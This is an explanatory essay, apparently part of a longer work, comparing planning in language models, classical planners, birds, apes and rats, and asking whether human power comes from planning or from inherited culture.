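### Planning problems with checkable answers

Formal planning problems test longer plans. Each problem lists the possible actions, the starting situation and the goal. For example, a truck can drive between connected cities, and a package in Paris has to reach London. The answer is a sequence of actions, which a program can check.

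Language models were bad at planning at first. Researchers often tested them on PlanBench, a set of problems that includes Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks and need at most 16 steps, but several studies concluded that language models could not reliably solve even these. When researchers replaced the names of the objects and actions with meaningless ones, the models failed almost completely, which suggested that they had been relying on familiar words.

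*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested later models, without tools, on 360 newly generated and much harder problems. These were of eight kinds, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The paper compared the models with classical planners, programs that solve such problems by explicit search, which had 30 minutes per problem. The best of these planners was Scorpion Maidu.

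| System | Problems solved | Solved with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

The earlier conclusion that language models cannot plan is therefore out of date. Some of the models' correct plans were hundreds of steps long, and one from GPT-5 had 1,729 steps.

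Gemini 3.1 Pro's success does not seem to be explained by its recognising similar problems from its training. Even under meaningless names, it often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem and never recognised the other four, but it lost seven problems in each group.

The results varied a lot between kinds of problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On 45 problems about planning routes and tasks for planetary rovers, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The language models did best on problems where the same pattern of actions repeats. They also used far more computing than the classical planners, which ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds.

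The models that did well were all reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each step becomes part of the input for the next one, so a model can try a sequence of actions and, if it fails, try another. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 probably did so much better because it was trained on problems that require reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning when the names were meaningless, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536 tokens, which suggests that it used the extra steps to make up for the missing clues.

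But GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 differ in many ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning in the way that the AlphaGo Zero comparison isolates the effect of search. That would require testing the same model on the same problems with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning also does not always involve search. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put all the blocks on the table and then built the required stacks, which works for any arrangement and doesn't require comparing alternatives.

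Planning problems of the same kind can often share a solution like this. *GenePlan* (2026) uses language models to develop a general procedure for each kind of problem, which can then solve new examples. As with the chess network, most of the work happens before the particular problem arrives. The procedures scored 0.91 on average for plan quality, compared with 0.93 for a classical planner that had 30 minutes for each problem. Shorter or more efficient plans score higher.

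### Does planning have to happen at run time?

Looking ahead at run time often adds little, because an agent that will meet many similar situations can do most of its planning in advance, or learn from something else that has. In most of the tasks that Hamrick and colleagues tried, planning at run time made little difference once the agent had planned during training.

Planning at run time adds most when an agent meets too many different situations to have a good answer ready for each, and when small mistakes have serious consequences. In Go, for example, a game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before, and a strong opponent will exploit a poor move. Formal planning problems with hundreds of objects are similar, unless a general procedure happens to solve them.

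The total effect of planning is harder to measure, because none of these experiments removed it completely from a strong player. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own searches, and the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues learned from Stockfish's. The Sokoban agent had no search to learn from, but it developed a way of planning. The version of MuZero that never looked more than one step ahead is probably the closest to a player without planning, and it got less than half of the full program's score.

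## Do other animals plan, and how do AI systems compare with them?

Researchers can find out what looking ahead adds to a Go program by switching off its search, but they can't do the same with an animal. Instead, they create situations in which an animal that plans would behave differently from one that acts out of habit, and then watch what it does. The results suggest that several species plan a little, especially in the crow family, but critics have found simpler explanations for many of these results.

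### Telling a plan from a habit

In psychology, a habit is a link, strengthened by past rewards, between a situation and a response. In the first half of the twentieth century, Clark Hull and others thought that such links drove most behaviour. Edward Tolman argued that animals also anticipate and compare the results of their actions. Solway and Botvinick, in *Goal-Directed Decision Making as Probabilistic Inference*, describe how researchers came to accept both ideas. On the current view, animals have one system for habits and another for goal-directed action, which chooses actions by predicting their outcomes and weighing how much the animal wants them.

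Experimenters usually distinguish planning from habit by changing how much an animal wants an outcome. A rat first learns that pulling a chain brings one food and pressing a lever brings another. The experimenter then lets it eat its fill of the lever's food, or makes it ill after eating that food. The rat has not pressed the lever since the food lost its appeal, so nothing has weakened the habit of pressing. In the right conditions, rats still press less as soon as they return to the lever, probably because they combine their knowledge of which food it delivers with how much they now want that food.

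Rats can also choose sequences of actions by their outcomes. In one experiment that Solway and Botvinick describe, rats got one sweet food for pressing the right lever and then the left, a different one for the opposite order, and nothing for pressing the same lever twice. After filling up on one food, they tended to choose the order that produced the other food. A preference for one lever cannot explain this, because both orders use each lever once.

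Experimenters can instead change what an action leads to. In 1930, Tolman and his colleague Honzik gave rats a maze with three routes. When a barrier blocked the shortest route, the rats tended to take the next shortest. When a barrier further along blocked both of these routes, they took the longest. The Swedish beavers that covered a loudspeaker and ignored the leak beside them did not adjust in this way.

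A rat that passes these tests chooses actions by their predicted results, so the simplest form of planning is probably common among mammals. But the rat is already hungry and the food is a few steps away. It is harder to show that an animal can prepare for a need it does not yet have.

### Breakfast for scrub-jays

According to the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis, only humans can set aside their present wants and act for future ones. Raby and colleagues tested this in 2007 on western scrub-jays, which hide spare food to eat later. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) explains that, for six days, each jay spent the first two hours of the morning in either a compartment that always had food at that time or one that never did. The food was powdered, so the birds could not store it. On the sixth evening, according to Science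 News Explores' *A meal plan for birds*, eight jays unexpectedly received whole pine nuts. They hid more of them in the compartment where they had gone without breakfast.

*Episodic memory in animals?*, a 2025 review, describes another version in which one compartment always had peanuts for breakfast and the other always had kibble. The jays preferred to store each food in the compartment that had not provided it.

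These birds had only one chance to store food, so they could not have learned from the success of earlier stores. But they might prefer to hide a food in places where they have not found it before, which Amodio and colleagues call compensatory caching. This preference could be useful without any foresight, because spreading each food widely would protect it from thieves that raid only one kind of food.

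Amodio and colleagues designed an experiment in which a planner and a compensator would choose different places. Eurasian jays visited three compartments in rotation, one each morning, and found food every other day. For a bird that began with food in compartment A, the nine mornings went like this:

| Compartment | Mornings with food | Mornings without food | Next visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 7 | 4 | Day 10, without food |
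| B | 5 | 2 and 8 | Day 11, with food |
| C | 3 and 9 | 6 | Day 12, without food |

On the afternoon of day nine, the bird received nuts and could hide them anywhere. A bird planning for the next morning should choose A, where it will be without food. A bird compensating for past shortages should choose B, which had provided food least often. The six birds that completed this version did neither consistently. An even spread across the compartments fitted the results best, with a probability of 0.72, compared with 0.16 for compensatory caching and 0.002 for planning.

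This is weaker evidence against planning than the last figure suggests. The jays had to keep track of two overlapping cycles, while the scrub-jays only had to remember that one compartment never had breakfast. Each visit also lasted 15 minutes instead of two hours, which may have been too short for the birds to get hungry or learn the pattern. However, *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*, another 2025 review, notes that the original result was not replicated in Canada jays.

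*Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds* (Brea, Clayton and Gerstner, 2023) proposes a simple rule that would explain the scrub-jays' behaviour. The simulated bird becomes gradually more inclined to store food in a place whenever it is hungry there. After several mornings without breakfast in a compartment, it stores more food there, without considering the next day. It also remembers what it stored, where and how long ago, and learns from what it finds when it returns. This model and a version with an explicit planner accounted equally well for 28 published experiments, including 11 on planning.

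Brea and colleagues also found that the published experiments used very few birds. When they simulated each experiment with the original number of birds, only about half of the runs reproduced the most important statistical results. With ten times as many birds, 85–90% did. A repeat of one of these experiments could therefore easily fail even if the original result was correct, so the results from Canada jays are weak evidence either way.

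### Apes, ravens and the value of a stone

Jays evolved to store food, so a specialised instinct could look like general foresight. Tests of tool use avoid this problem in species that rarely use tools in the wild. In the standard design, the "spoon test", an animal sees or learns about a problem, later chooses an object in a different place, and has to keep it until the problem is available again.

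*What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) describes a test of this kind that Mulcahy and Call gave to bonobos and orangutans in 2006. The apes first learned to get a reward by pushing a tube into an apparatus, or by using a hook to reach a bottle. Later, with the apparatus blocked, they could pick from a set of objects, only one of which would work. Keepers then led them to a waiting room and removed whatever they had left behind. After an hour, or 14 hours in one experiment, the apes could return and use what they had brought with them. They chose the working tool more often than they would have by chance.

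As a control, Mulcahy and Call rewarded other apes for coming back with the hook, without requiring them to use it. If apes had merely learned that carrying a hook earned a reward, this group should have done as well as the apes in the main experiments. They brought back a correct tool in only 2 of 16 trials. Mulcahy and Call concluded that those in the main experiments had planned. Lind replies that the control also made the link between hook and reward less clear, so an animal learning by association would have done badly too.

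*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) tested five hand-raised ravens. The birds learned to open a box by dropping a stone into it, and to trade a token with a person for food. They also learned that some other objects were useless. An hour after seeing the box without a stone, or the person without a token, they had to choose from a tray in a different place and then wait. In some experiments, the tray also held a small piece of food they could eat immediately.

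| Wait before the object became useful | Food on the tray? | Chose the stone | Chose the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | No | 50 of 56 | 143 of 144 |
| 17 hours | No | 17 of 18 | 24 of 24 |
| 15 minutes | Yes | 31 of 42 | 41 of 56 |
| Very short | Yes | 42 of 42 | 56 of 56 |

By chance, the ravens would have chosen correctly one time in four, or one in five when the food was also on the tray. When the tray held no useful object, they always took the food, so they did want it. They gave it up more often when the larger reward would come sooner, which Kabadayi and Osvath took as a sign that the ravens considered how long they would have to wait. The ravens also chose correctly on all eight of their first trials, before they could have learned that saving an object would lead to a reward. One raven invented a way to open the box without the stone, which invalidated part of her experiment.

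Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf disputed the conclusion later that year. The stone and the token had earned the ravens food in training and the other objects had not, so the birds may have picked whichever object they liked best at that moment, with no thought of using it later. A study of children has since shown that this is a real possibility. Children under five remembered a problem they had seen, but when offered two valuable objects, only one of which would solve it, they chose at random.

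Lind turned the objection into a simulation. The simulated animal stores a value for each thing it perceives and for each action it can take, and updates these values after every step:

change in value = learning rate × (reward received + learned value of what comes next − current value)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.2, the reward is worth 6 and every learned value starts at zero. The raven picks up the token, meets the person, hands over the token and eats. After one trade, the sight of the person is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, but the token is still worth nothing, because the sight of the person had no value when the raven picked it up. On the second trade, the token leads to something worth 1.2, so its value rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. After 35 trades, the number the ravens had in training, the token is worth about 5.98. The small piece of food is worth 2 in the simulation, so the raven will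 usually leave it and take the token, even on its first trial, which looks like self-control.

The simulation chose the useful objects well above chance, as the ravens and apes had. It also did worse when the tray held food and the wait was 15 minutes, and chose almost perfectly when the wait was very short. Lind attributes the near-perfect result to the fact that, with the very short wait, a correct choice led straight to a reward every time. But the simulation did worse than the ravens with the stone, and better than the apes in the control with the hook. A simpler version, in which only rewards could strengthen an action and objects could not acquire value, did not reproduce the results at all.

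Osvath and Kabadayi define flexible planning as making decisions about futures beyond one's senses, in areas where one has no inborn disposition. Lind points out that his simulation meets this definition. But the simulation never predicts what an action will lead to and, like the Pong learner, only stores how well things have turned out. Lind's result shows that the definition is too loose and that these experiments cannot distinguish a planner from a good associative learner, though the ravens may still have been planning.

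Lind also argues that associative learning must be powerful because programs that use it can beat people at video games, chess and Go. Video games are better evidence for this than chess and Go, where the programs that beat human champions also searched through possible moves.

### Crows choosing between useful tools

In *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*, Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) offered crows several useful objects, because an animal offered only one might choose it simply as a favourite. The team included Taylor and Suddendorf, who had criticised the raven study, as well as researchers more inclined to credit animals with foresight, and they registered the method in advance.

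The crows learned to use a stick to get food out of a tube, a stone to make a platform collapse and a hook to operate a food dispenser. They then learned how a trial would go:

1. A crow looks at an apparatus with food in it for one minute, then moves to the next compartment, where it can no longer see the apparatus.
2. Five minutes later, it chooses one of five objects: the stick, the stone, the hook, a ball or a tiny piece of apple.
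3. Ten minutes after that, it goes back to the apparatus with whatever it chose.

In training, the apparatus was always the tube. The crows could usually have succeeded just by learning to take the stick, so Boeckle and colleagues alternated trials in which the stick was the best choice with trials in which the tube held only apple and the tray held meat, which the crows preferred. On the meat trials, the best choice was to take the meat and ignore the tube.

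For the test, Boeckle and colleagues used the platform and the dispenser on alternate trials. The crows had never experienced this sequence of events with either. An associative learner of the kind that Lind simulated should have favoured the stick, which had brought the most food. Of the four crows that got this far, one chose correctly in 9 of 10 trials, two in 7 and one in 3. A crow choosing at random among the five objects would have less than a one in a thousand chance of scoring at least 7. The crows never took the ball or the apple, so the researchers also calculated the odds as if there had been only three objects, and the same three birds still scored above chance.

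This is the best of the four experiments, because an object that was right on one trial was wrong on the next. However, only four crows were left for the test, as five of the original nine dropped out during training. A crow could also pass without foresight. The crows already knew which tool went with which apparatus, so a crow could remember the last apparatus it saw and pick the tool that went with it, without expecting to see the apparatus again. To rule this out, Boeckle and colleagues suggest removing or destroying the apparatus in front of the bird. A crow that was thinking ahead should then take the apple, while one that was only matching tools to apparatuses would still take the stone.

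Experiments also suggest that New Caledonian crows can keep a hidden problem in mind. In *New Caledonian Crows Use Mental Representations to Solve Metatool Problems* (Gruber, Schiestl and colleagues, 2019), crows had to use one tool to get another, with each stage of the problem out of sight of the others. Parrots have had easier tests. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that six of eight Goffin's cockatoos held on to a stick between uses when there was more food to reach, but they needed it again only moments later.

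Researchers still disagree about whether other animals plan. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, a 2024 review, lists squirrel monkeys among the animals that have prepared for a need they did not feel at the time, and rats and rhesus macaques among those that have failed to. It adds that critics doubt whether even the successes involve human-like foresight. Most likely, some birds and apes can plan for a familiar problem some minutes ahead, and perhaps as far as the next day. Nobody has shown that they can put together a long plan from steps they have not practised.

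### Where planning helps an animal survive

Planning seems useful, yet some animals do little of it. In *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, Mugan and MacIver (2020) suggest that how much an animal plans depends on where it lives. They simulated a prey animal trying to cross a grid to safety while a predator chased it.

One kind of prey planned each move by imagining its own possible moves and the predator's likely replies, examining up to 5,000 future states. With four directions available, six moves make 4^6 = 4,096 sequences, so it could look only about six moves ahead, although safety was at least fourteen moves away. The other kind followed habits. It picked a route that had worked before, favouring the most successful, and followed it to the end whatever the predator did.

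In open surroundings, like the middle of the sea, prey that could see further survived more often, but habit did about as well as planning because the best escape was nearly always the same, along the edge of the space. Habit also did well in very cluttered surroundings, like a coral reef, where there were few possible routes. Planning was clearly better in surroundings between these extremes, where open ground alternated with clumps of cover, as in a savanna. There the prey could hide behind an obstacle, wait to see which way the predator went and leave by the other side, which it couldn't do by following a fixed route.

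Planning also depended on good eyesight. In the patchy landscapes, a planner that could see no more than five cells ahead did no better than habit-following prey with a clear view. It often lost sight of the predator and had to plan for all the places where the predator might be. Animals can see at least a hundred times further in air than in water, so Mugan and MacIver propose that planning of this kind became worthwhile after vertebrates moved onto land.

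Even in patchy landscapes, the prey did not have to plan all the time. Mugan and MacIver found that prey that planned only when entering or crossing an area with many ways out, and used habits elsewhere, survived about as often as prey that planned at every step. Rats also seem to plan selectively. They pause at difficult junctions in a maze, and during the pause, activity in the hippocampus, a brain region that represents places, represents places further along the paths they could take. When a problem stays the same, rats gradually shift from planning to habit, much as AI developers use training to reduce the search needed at run time.

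The simulation probably exaggerates the advantage of planning. The planner had a full map and an accurate model of the predator's behaviour, which few real animals have, while the habits were just fixed routes. Mugan and MacIver did not include a policy that responds to the predator's position at every step without looking ahead. Such a policy might have closed much of the gap, although an animal would have to survive enough chases to learn it.

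### Children and machines in the same arena

Researchers usually compare animals and AI systems using different tasks, giving a raven a box and a stone, for example, and a program a chess board. They can give both the same task in the Animal-AI environment, a simulated arena with ramps, tunnels, see-through walls and movable blocks. Voudouris, Alhas and colleagues (2023) present it as a virtual laboratory in *The Animal-AI Environment*. A player moves around the arena, collecting green and yellow balls and avoiding red balls and dangerous areas of floor.

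The Animal-AI test set contains 900 tasks in ten levels, based on laboratory experiments with animals. The early levels involve going to visible food or getting round a wall. Later ones involve remembering where food disappeared, or using an object as a tool to reach food. In 2019, more than 60 teams entered programs in a competition that used these tasks, which the teams had not seen in advance. In 2022, Voudouris and colleagues gave 40 of the tasks, four from each level, to 59 children aged six to ten.

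In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) gave three language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) the same 40 tasks, and each model tried every task three times. After each move, the model received a picture of what was in front of it. It could write out its reasoning before replying with short commands to go a certain distance or turn by a certain angle.

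The models completed some tasks in the two easiest levels and very few after that. The children did better at every level, and no model ever beat the ten best programs from the competition. Mecattaf and colleagues then gave the models a worked example, to match a two-minute video the children had watched. On the first three levels, this helped GPT-4o, made Gemini slightly worse and had mixed effects on Claude. With 12 attempts per level, one extra success raises a score by about eight percentage points, so these differences may mean little.

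These models are now more than two years old, and newer ones plan far better, at least on formal problems, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models could do in the arena. The experiment is more useful for showing how hard it is to make a fair comparison.

Much of the models' difficulty came from controlling a body. A child could adjust direction at every moment, while a model had to commit to "turn 180 degrees" before looking again, so it could turn past food lying to one side. Models often lined up almost correctly with a ball but just missed it. To limit costs, Mecattaf and colleagues also stopped each attempt after 30 sets of commands, which made tasks with many small movements harder. A model with an excellent plan could fail for any of these reasons. Animal researchers have the same problem. A raven that was too frightened to go near the box could not take part in the stone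 experiments.

The children, language models and competition programs also differed in experience. The children had spent years handling real objects and could learn from one task to the next. The language models had read an enormous amount about objects but began every task afresh. The competition programs had practised in the arena itself. Training a language model on similar tasks would make up for its clumsy controls, but it would also make it harder to tell whether the model had learned to solve new problems or only problems like the ones it was trained on. The same uncertainty applies to a raven that has made 35 practice trades.

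A good score would not prove much about planning, because a player could find hidden food by heading for the spot where it disappeared, without comparing any alternatives. The habit test would be more informative. Researchers could let children and programs collect green balls until they were good at it, show them in a separate room that collecting green balls now loses points, and then return them to the original arena. A planner should avoid the green balls at once. A program that had only learned to approach them would keep collecting them until it had lost points in the arena.

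Researchers can also examine and change a program's internal workings. When they edited the routes that a Sokoban-playing network had formed internally, this changed where it went, which is stronger evidence of planning than any available for crows. The closest evidence from animals is the recordings of brain activity in rats at junctions, but a recording alone does not show that the rat uses this activity to choose a path. We may therefore end up knowing more about how some AI systems plan than about how any bird does.

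### Planners that change very little

On a favourable reading of the bird experiments, a New Caledonian crow can see a problem, work out what it will need and fetch it. Yet the crow changes its forest little. Beavers and termites change their surroundings far more, with much less sign of foresight. If planning gives an agent power over its environment, we might expect animals that plan to have a more noticeable effect on theirs.

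An animal that has little effect on its environment may still be able to change more than it needs to, but crows can't do much more than they do. Their size alone doesn't explain this, since termites are much smaller and build mounds by working in large numbers over a long time. The longest wait in the raven experiments was 17 hours, and an animal that can plan only that far ahead cannot plan a year-long project such as a termite mound. Evolution can equip termites to build one without any of them planning it.

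The crow experiments also involved only one choice of tool and one use of it, both of which people had taught the birds. This is much simpler than the chains of events across different domains that Yudkowsky has in mind. Someone who thinks planning is sufficient for power can therefore say that crows don't plan well enough to gain it.

Another possibility is that crows have too little to plan with. Some wild New Caledonian crows make hooked tools, but observers have not seen this in the population that Boeckle and colleagues took their birds from. Within five months in an aviary, several of those birds had learned to operate a dispenser with a hook. Their ability to plan had probably changed very little in that time, but people had given them the hook and the dispenser and taught them to use the two together.

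## Are humans powerful because they plan or because they inherit culture?

Human power is the main evidence that planning makes agents powerful. But people get most of their tools and skills from others, so some of that power may come instead from cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that improve over generations because people copy and modify them.

### Chimpanzees and mice

A popular argument starts from humans' power over chimpanzees. Humans can protect a forest or clear it, and the chimpanzees cannot stop them. This power probably comes from intelligence, since physical strength doesn't explain it. Chimpanzees should have been careful about creating humans if they'd had the choice, and humans should be equally careful about creating anything more intelligent than themselves.

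Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. A large difference in intelligence therefore does not always produce a large difference in power. A defender of the argument could reply that intelligence brings control over other species only above some threshold, which neither chimpanzees nor mice have reached. That may be true, but crossing the threshold might depend on learning from others as much as on planning.

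Carlsmith also suggests that a single human with no education or help would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Such a person would have very little of humanity's power, despite having the brain that is supposed to explain it.

His most important objection is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people control much of how they build AI. This is a reason to doubt that humans will end up like the chimpanzees, but it does not help explain where human power comes from.

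### Hunting an armadillo

Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, attributes human power to the ability to reason about cause and effect. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which has evolved defences such as speed, armour or poison. Other animals overcome these defences by evolving better weapons or stronger livers, which takes many generations. Humans can invent a trap, or a way to remove a poison, within one lifetime. The organisms they eat can respond only by evolving, which gives humans an enormous advantage. Pinker notes that prehistoric humans probably drove many large animals extinct when they first entered new regions.

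One of his examples is how the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon, hunt armadillos, which live in long burrows with several entrances. The hunters find a burrow by the insects around its entrance, light a smoky fire there, and see where else smoke comes out. They block those holes with earth, listen for the animal moving underground, and dig. On one hunt, after they had dug several holes without finding the armadillo, a hunter tied a knot in a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others put their ears to the ground, heard the knot, and dug in the right place at the first attempt.

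The man with the vine was probably planning, since he seems to have predicted what the knot would do and used the prediction to solve a new problem. But the hunters had learned some of their methods from earlier generations, as Pinker says, and they needed several people who could talk to each other. He includes language and cooperation in the cognitive niche, partly because people can share knowledge without losing it. He reports that men in hunter-gatherer societies produce less food than they eat until they are about 18 and produce the most at 32, so hunting evidently takes a long time to learn.

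Pinker agrees that people inherit a great deal from their culture. He and his opponents disagree mainly about how much people need to understand what they inherit.

### Copying a better bow

In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that the average human is probably better than the average chimpanzee at planning and causal reasoning, but deny that this is enough to explain how humans came to live almost everywhere on land. In the central Arctic, winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit there made parkas from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and wore five layers on their feet. They sewed waterproof seams with needles that made holes narrower than the thread. They also needed snow houses, lamps that burned seal fat, harpoons, and bows made from driftwood and strengthened with sinew. Boyd and colleagues doubt that anyone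 could work all this out alone.

They argue that such tools can improve without anyone understanding them. Suppose you notice that your uncle's bow shoots further than yours. His is thicker and less tapered, and he attaches the sinew with a different plait. You copy all three features, although only the plait makes a difference. Somebody else may combine that plait with the shape of a neighbour's excellent bow and make a better bow than anyone had before. The bow is optimised without planning, like the routes of the taxi firm that kept the fastest ones.

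Copying does not automatically make a population better off. Suppose a good hunting method is worth 10 points and the effort of working it out subtracts 3, so people who do the work gain 7. Someone who copies a method avoids that effort and gains 10 if the method still suits the environment. While copiers are rare, they mostly copy people who have recently worked something out, so they do better than those people and copying spreads. But copiers then increasingly copy each other, and their methods go out of date as the environment changes. Copying stops spreading when copied methods work only 70% of the time, because copiers then also gain 7 on average. At that point, the population is no better off than before anyone copied.

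Boyd and colleagues describe three ways for copying to do more than this. People can work things out when that is easy and copy when it is hard, make small improvements to what they copy, or copy whoever is most successful. In each case, people still have to learn something from the world, even if only whose bow shoots furthest.

### Explorers and lost kayaks

Boyd and colleagues support their account with what they call the "lost European explorer experiment". In 1845, Sir John Franklin set out to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, an extensive library and enough food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic. When food ran short, the men tried to escape on foot, and all died. Yet the Netsilik Inuit had lived in the area for almost a thousand years, and their name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat". The Norwegian explorer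 Roald Amundsen later spent two winters on the island. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and his crew survived.

Franklin's men were presumably as intelligent as the Netsilik and had about two years to learn, so general intelligence is not enough in every environment. But the case is not a clean test of planning against culture. The men suffered from scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning, and the crews of two ships needed far more food than the small groups in which the Inuit lived. They had also inherited a rich culture, but it had developed in a different environment. And Amundsen's decision to seek out the Netsilik may itself have been good planning.

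The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland provide better evidence. In the 1820s, an epidemic apparently killed the older people who knew most, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their belongings. For about forty years the group had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears. They could not hunt caribou and caught few fish, although fish were plentiful. Their population fell. They remembered that kayaks existed but could not work out how to make one. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived in about 1862 and showed them, they adopted the lost tools at once.

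The Polar Inuit already knew how to live in the Arctic and had good reason to want a kayak. But the group was small, and it is unclear how hard they tried to build one.

In both cases, people with normal brains lacked the culture they needed. A chimpanzee living with the Netsilik would have the opposite problem. Even after two winters around their culture, it would not learn to sew a waterproof boot, because it lacks a human brain. If human power depends on both brains and culture, removing either one will remove most of the power, so we can't tell from these comparisons which contributes more.

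### Apes and toddlers

Humans may be able to use culture because they are especially good at learning from each other, rather than better at reasoning in general. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this idea in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) by giving the same tasks to 230 chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children (Mongabay, *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes*, 2007). The children and apes did about equally well on physical tasks, which involved space, quantities and causes. On social tasks, such as communicating and learning from others, the children did more than twice as well. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of task.

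The critics included de Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008), who objected that the apes' social skills were tested with humans, so only the children were dealing with their own species. Apes learn from others, and accurately pass on what they learn, when they can watch a familiar ape or a human they have bonded with. Tomasello and Call (2008) replied to similar criticisms from Boesch. In *Assessing the validity of ape-human comparisons*, they argued that experimenters had controlled for most of these problems, and that captive apes, especially those raised by humans, may have more cognitive skills than wild ones.

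This dispute mainly affects the social results. The physical results have a different weakness, because they come from toddlers, who are too young to build kayaks. Adults are far better at physical reasoning than apes, possibly because culture has taught them or because their brains have matured. The tasks may also miss important differences. When other researchers gave the same tasks to 18 macaques and baboons, the monkeys' results were largely comparable to the apes'.

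### Improving a wheel without understanding it

Maxime Derex and colleagues (including Boyd) published an experiment in 2019 that tested whether technology can improve without better understanding. Springer Nature Communities' *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes a wheel that rolls down a one-metre track and has four spokes, each with a weight that can slide towards or away from the hub. Students worked in chains of five, and each had five attempts to make the wheel faster. Every student after the first began by seeing the previous student's last two designs and their speeds.

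Over the five students in a chain, the average speed of the wheels rose from about 124 to 146 metres per hour, and the fastest possible was about 154. Each student also took a test in which they picked the faster wheel from each of ten pairs. The first students in the chains averaged 4.6 correct answers and the last 4.5, so their understanding apparently had not improved along with the wheels. In a second version, students could also pass on a written theory, but the wheels did not improve any faster, because most of the theories were wrong or incomplete. Students who inherited a theory about one property of the wheel understood that property better and the other important one worse.

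François Osiurak and colleagues thought the test might have hidden an improvement in understanding. One of its three possible answers, that there was no difference between the two wheels, was always wrong. Students who assumed that all three answers were equally common could have lost about a third of the marks. Osiurak's team built their own wheel and used a longer test without this option. This time, understanding increased along the chains as the wheels got faster.

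In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version with 90 people. The wheels again got faster. People's written theories also improved over the first four generations, and better theories were associated with faster wheels. But scores on the original test were unrelated to wheel speed or the quality of the theories, perhaps because the test asked people to compare wheels when they had practised building them. Högberg and colleagues also doubt that a short task at a laptop reveals much about how people learned to make bows over a lifetime of hunting.

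Even if the students' understanding did not improve, they did not make changes at random. The researcher Olivier Morin observes in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that they avoided changes that would have made the wheel worse in every respect.

These experiments measured whether understanding rose together with speed, which does not show how much understanding contributed. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, changed how much people could use reasoning. They ran two experiments with a total of 900 people, again in chains of five. Each person worked on one of three versions of the task, all of which had 12^4 = 20,736 possible settings:

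- In the first, people adjusted a digital wheel and watched it roll.
- In the second, they adjusted four sliders. The payments were the same as for the wheel, but nobody mentioned a wheel.
- In the third, Saral and colleagues shuffled the payments at random among the settings, so the result of one setting said nothing about the others.

Payments rose over the generations even in the third version, so copying good results and trying new settings can produce improvement without any causal reasoning. People did better when the payments followed a pattern. In the second experiment, the pattern added about 3.9 pence per attempt, roughly as much as four generations of copying with shuffled payments, which added about 1 penny per generation. Knowing that the task involved a wheel gave no further advantage.

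The benefit came mainly in the first three generations. The goal in this experiment was to get the wheel to roll, but as slowly as possible, so the best settings were close to many that earned nothing. A rough idea of how the wheel worked helped people get close to the best settings, but it was not accurate enough to guide the last improvements.

The experiment probably understates what culture can do, because each person inherited only two designs from one predecessor. It may also overstate the value of reasoning, because shuffling the payments made blind tinkering harder as well as removing the pattern people could reason about. After the shuffle, similar settings no longer gave similar results. Boyd and colleagues explain that about half of small random changes to a reasonable bow will improve it, which would not be true if every small change led to an unrelated result.

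Interviews with real bow-makers also suggest that people can make effective bows with only a partial understanding of how they work. ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) reports that Jacob Harris and Brian Wood asked 64 skilled Hadza bow-makers in Tanzania how small changes to a bow would affect arrow speed or noise. The bow-makers understood some of the effects but not others, and older men knew no more than younger ones. Custom seemed to determine some of their design choices. Yet their bows are powerful enough to kill a wide range of prey. Harris does not think the cognitive and cultural accounts exclude each other.

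All the wheel experiments began with a working wheel, and the Hadza boys begin by copying their elders' bows. Saral and colleagues accept that inventing something new may require more reasoning than improving something that already exists.

### Much more power with a similar brain

According to Boyd and colleagues, behaviourally modern humans were living in Africa by 70,000 years ago. Their brains were probably much like ours, but they had no farms, cities or engines. *Trust and Cooperation* attributes the changes of the last 10,000 years or so to cultural evolution, because genetic evolution is too slow to explain them.

 

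This is the strongest evidence against the idea that differences in planning explain differences in power, at least if planning ability means the ability people are born with. But people also inherit calendars, maps, writing and arithmetic, all of which help them plan. An engineer who can calculate the load on a bridge before building it is a better planner than an equally intelligent person who cannot multiply. Culture may therefore have increased human power partly by improving planning. Population growth, specialisation and trade may also have contributed.

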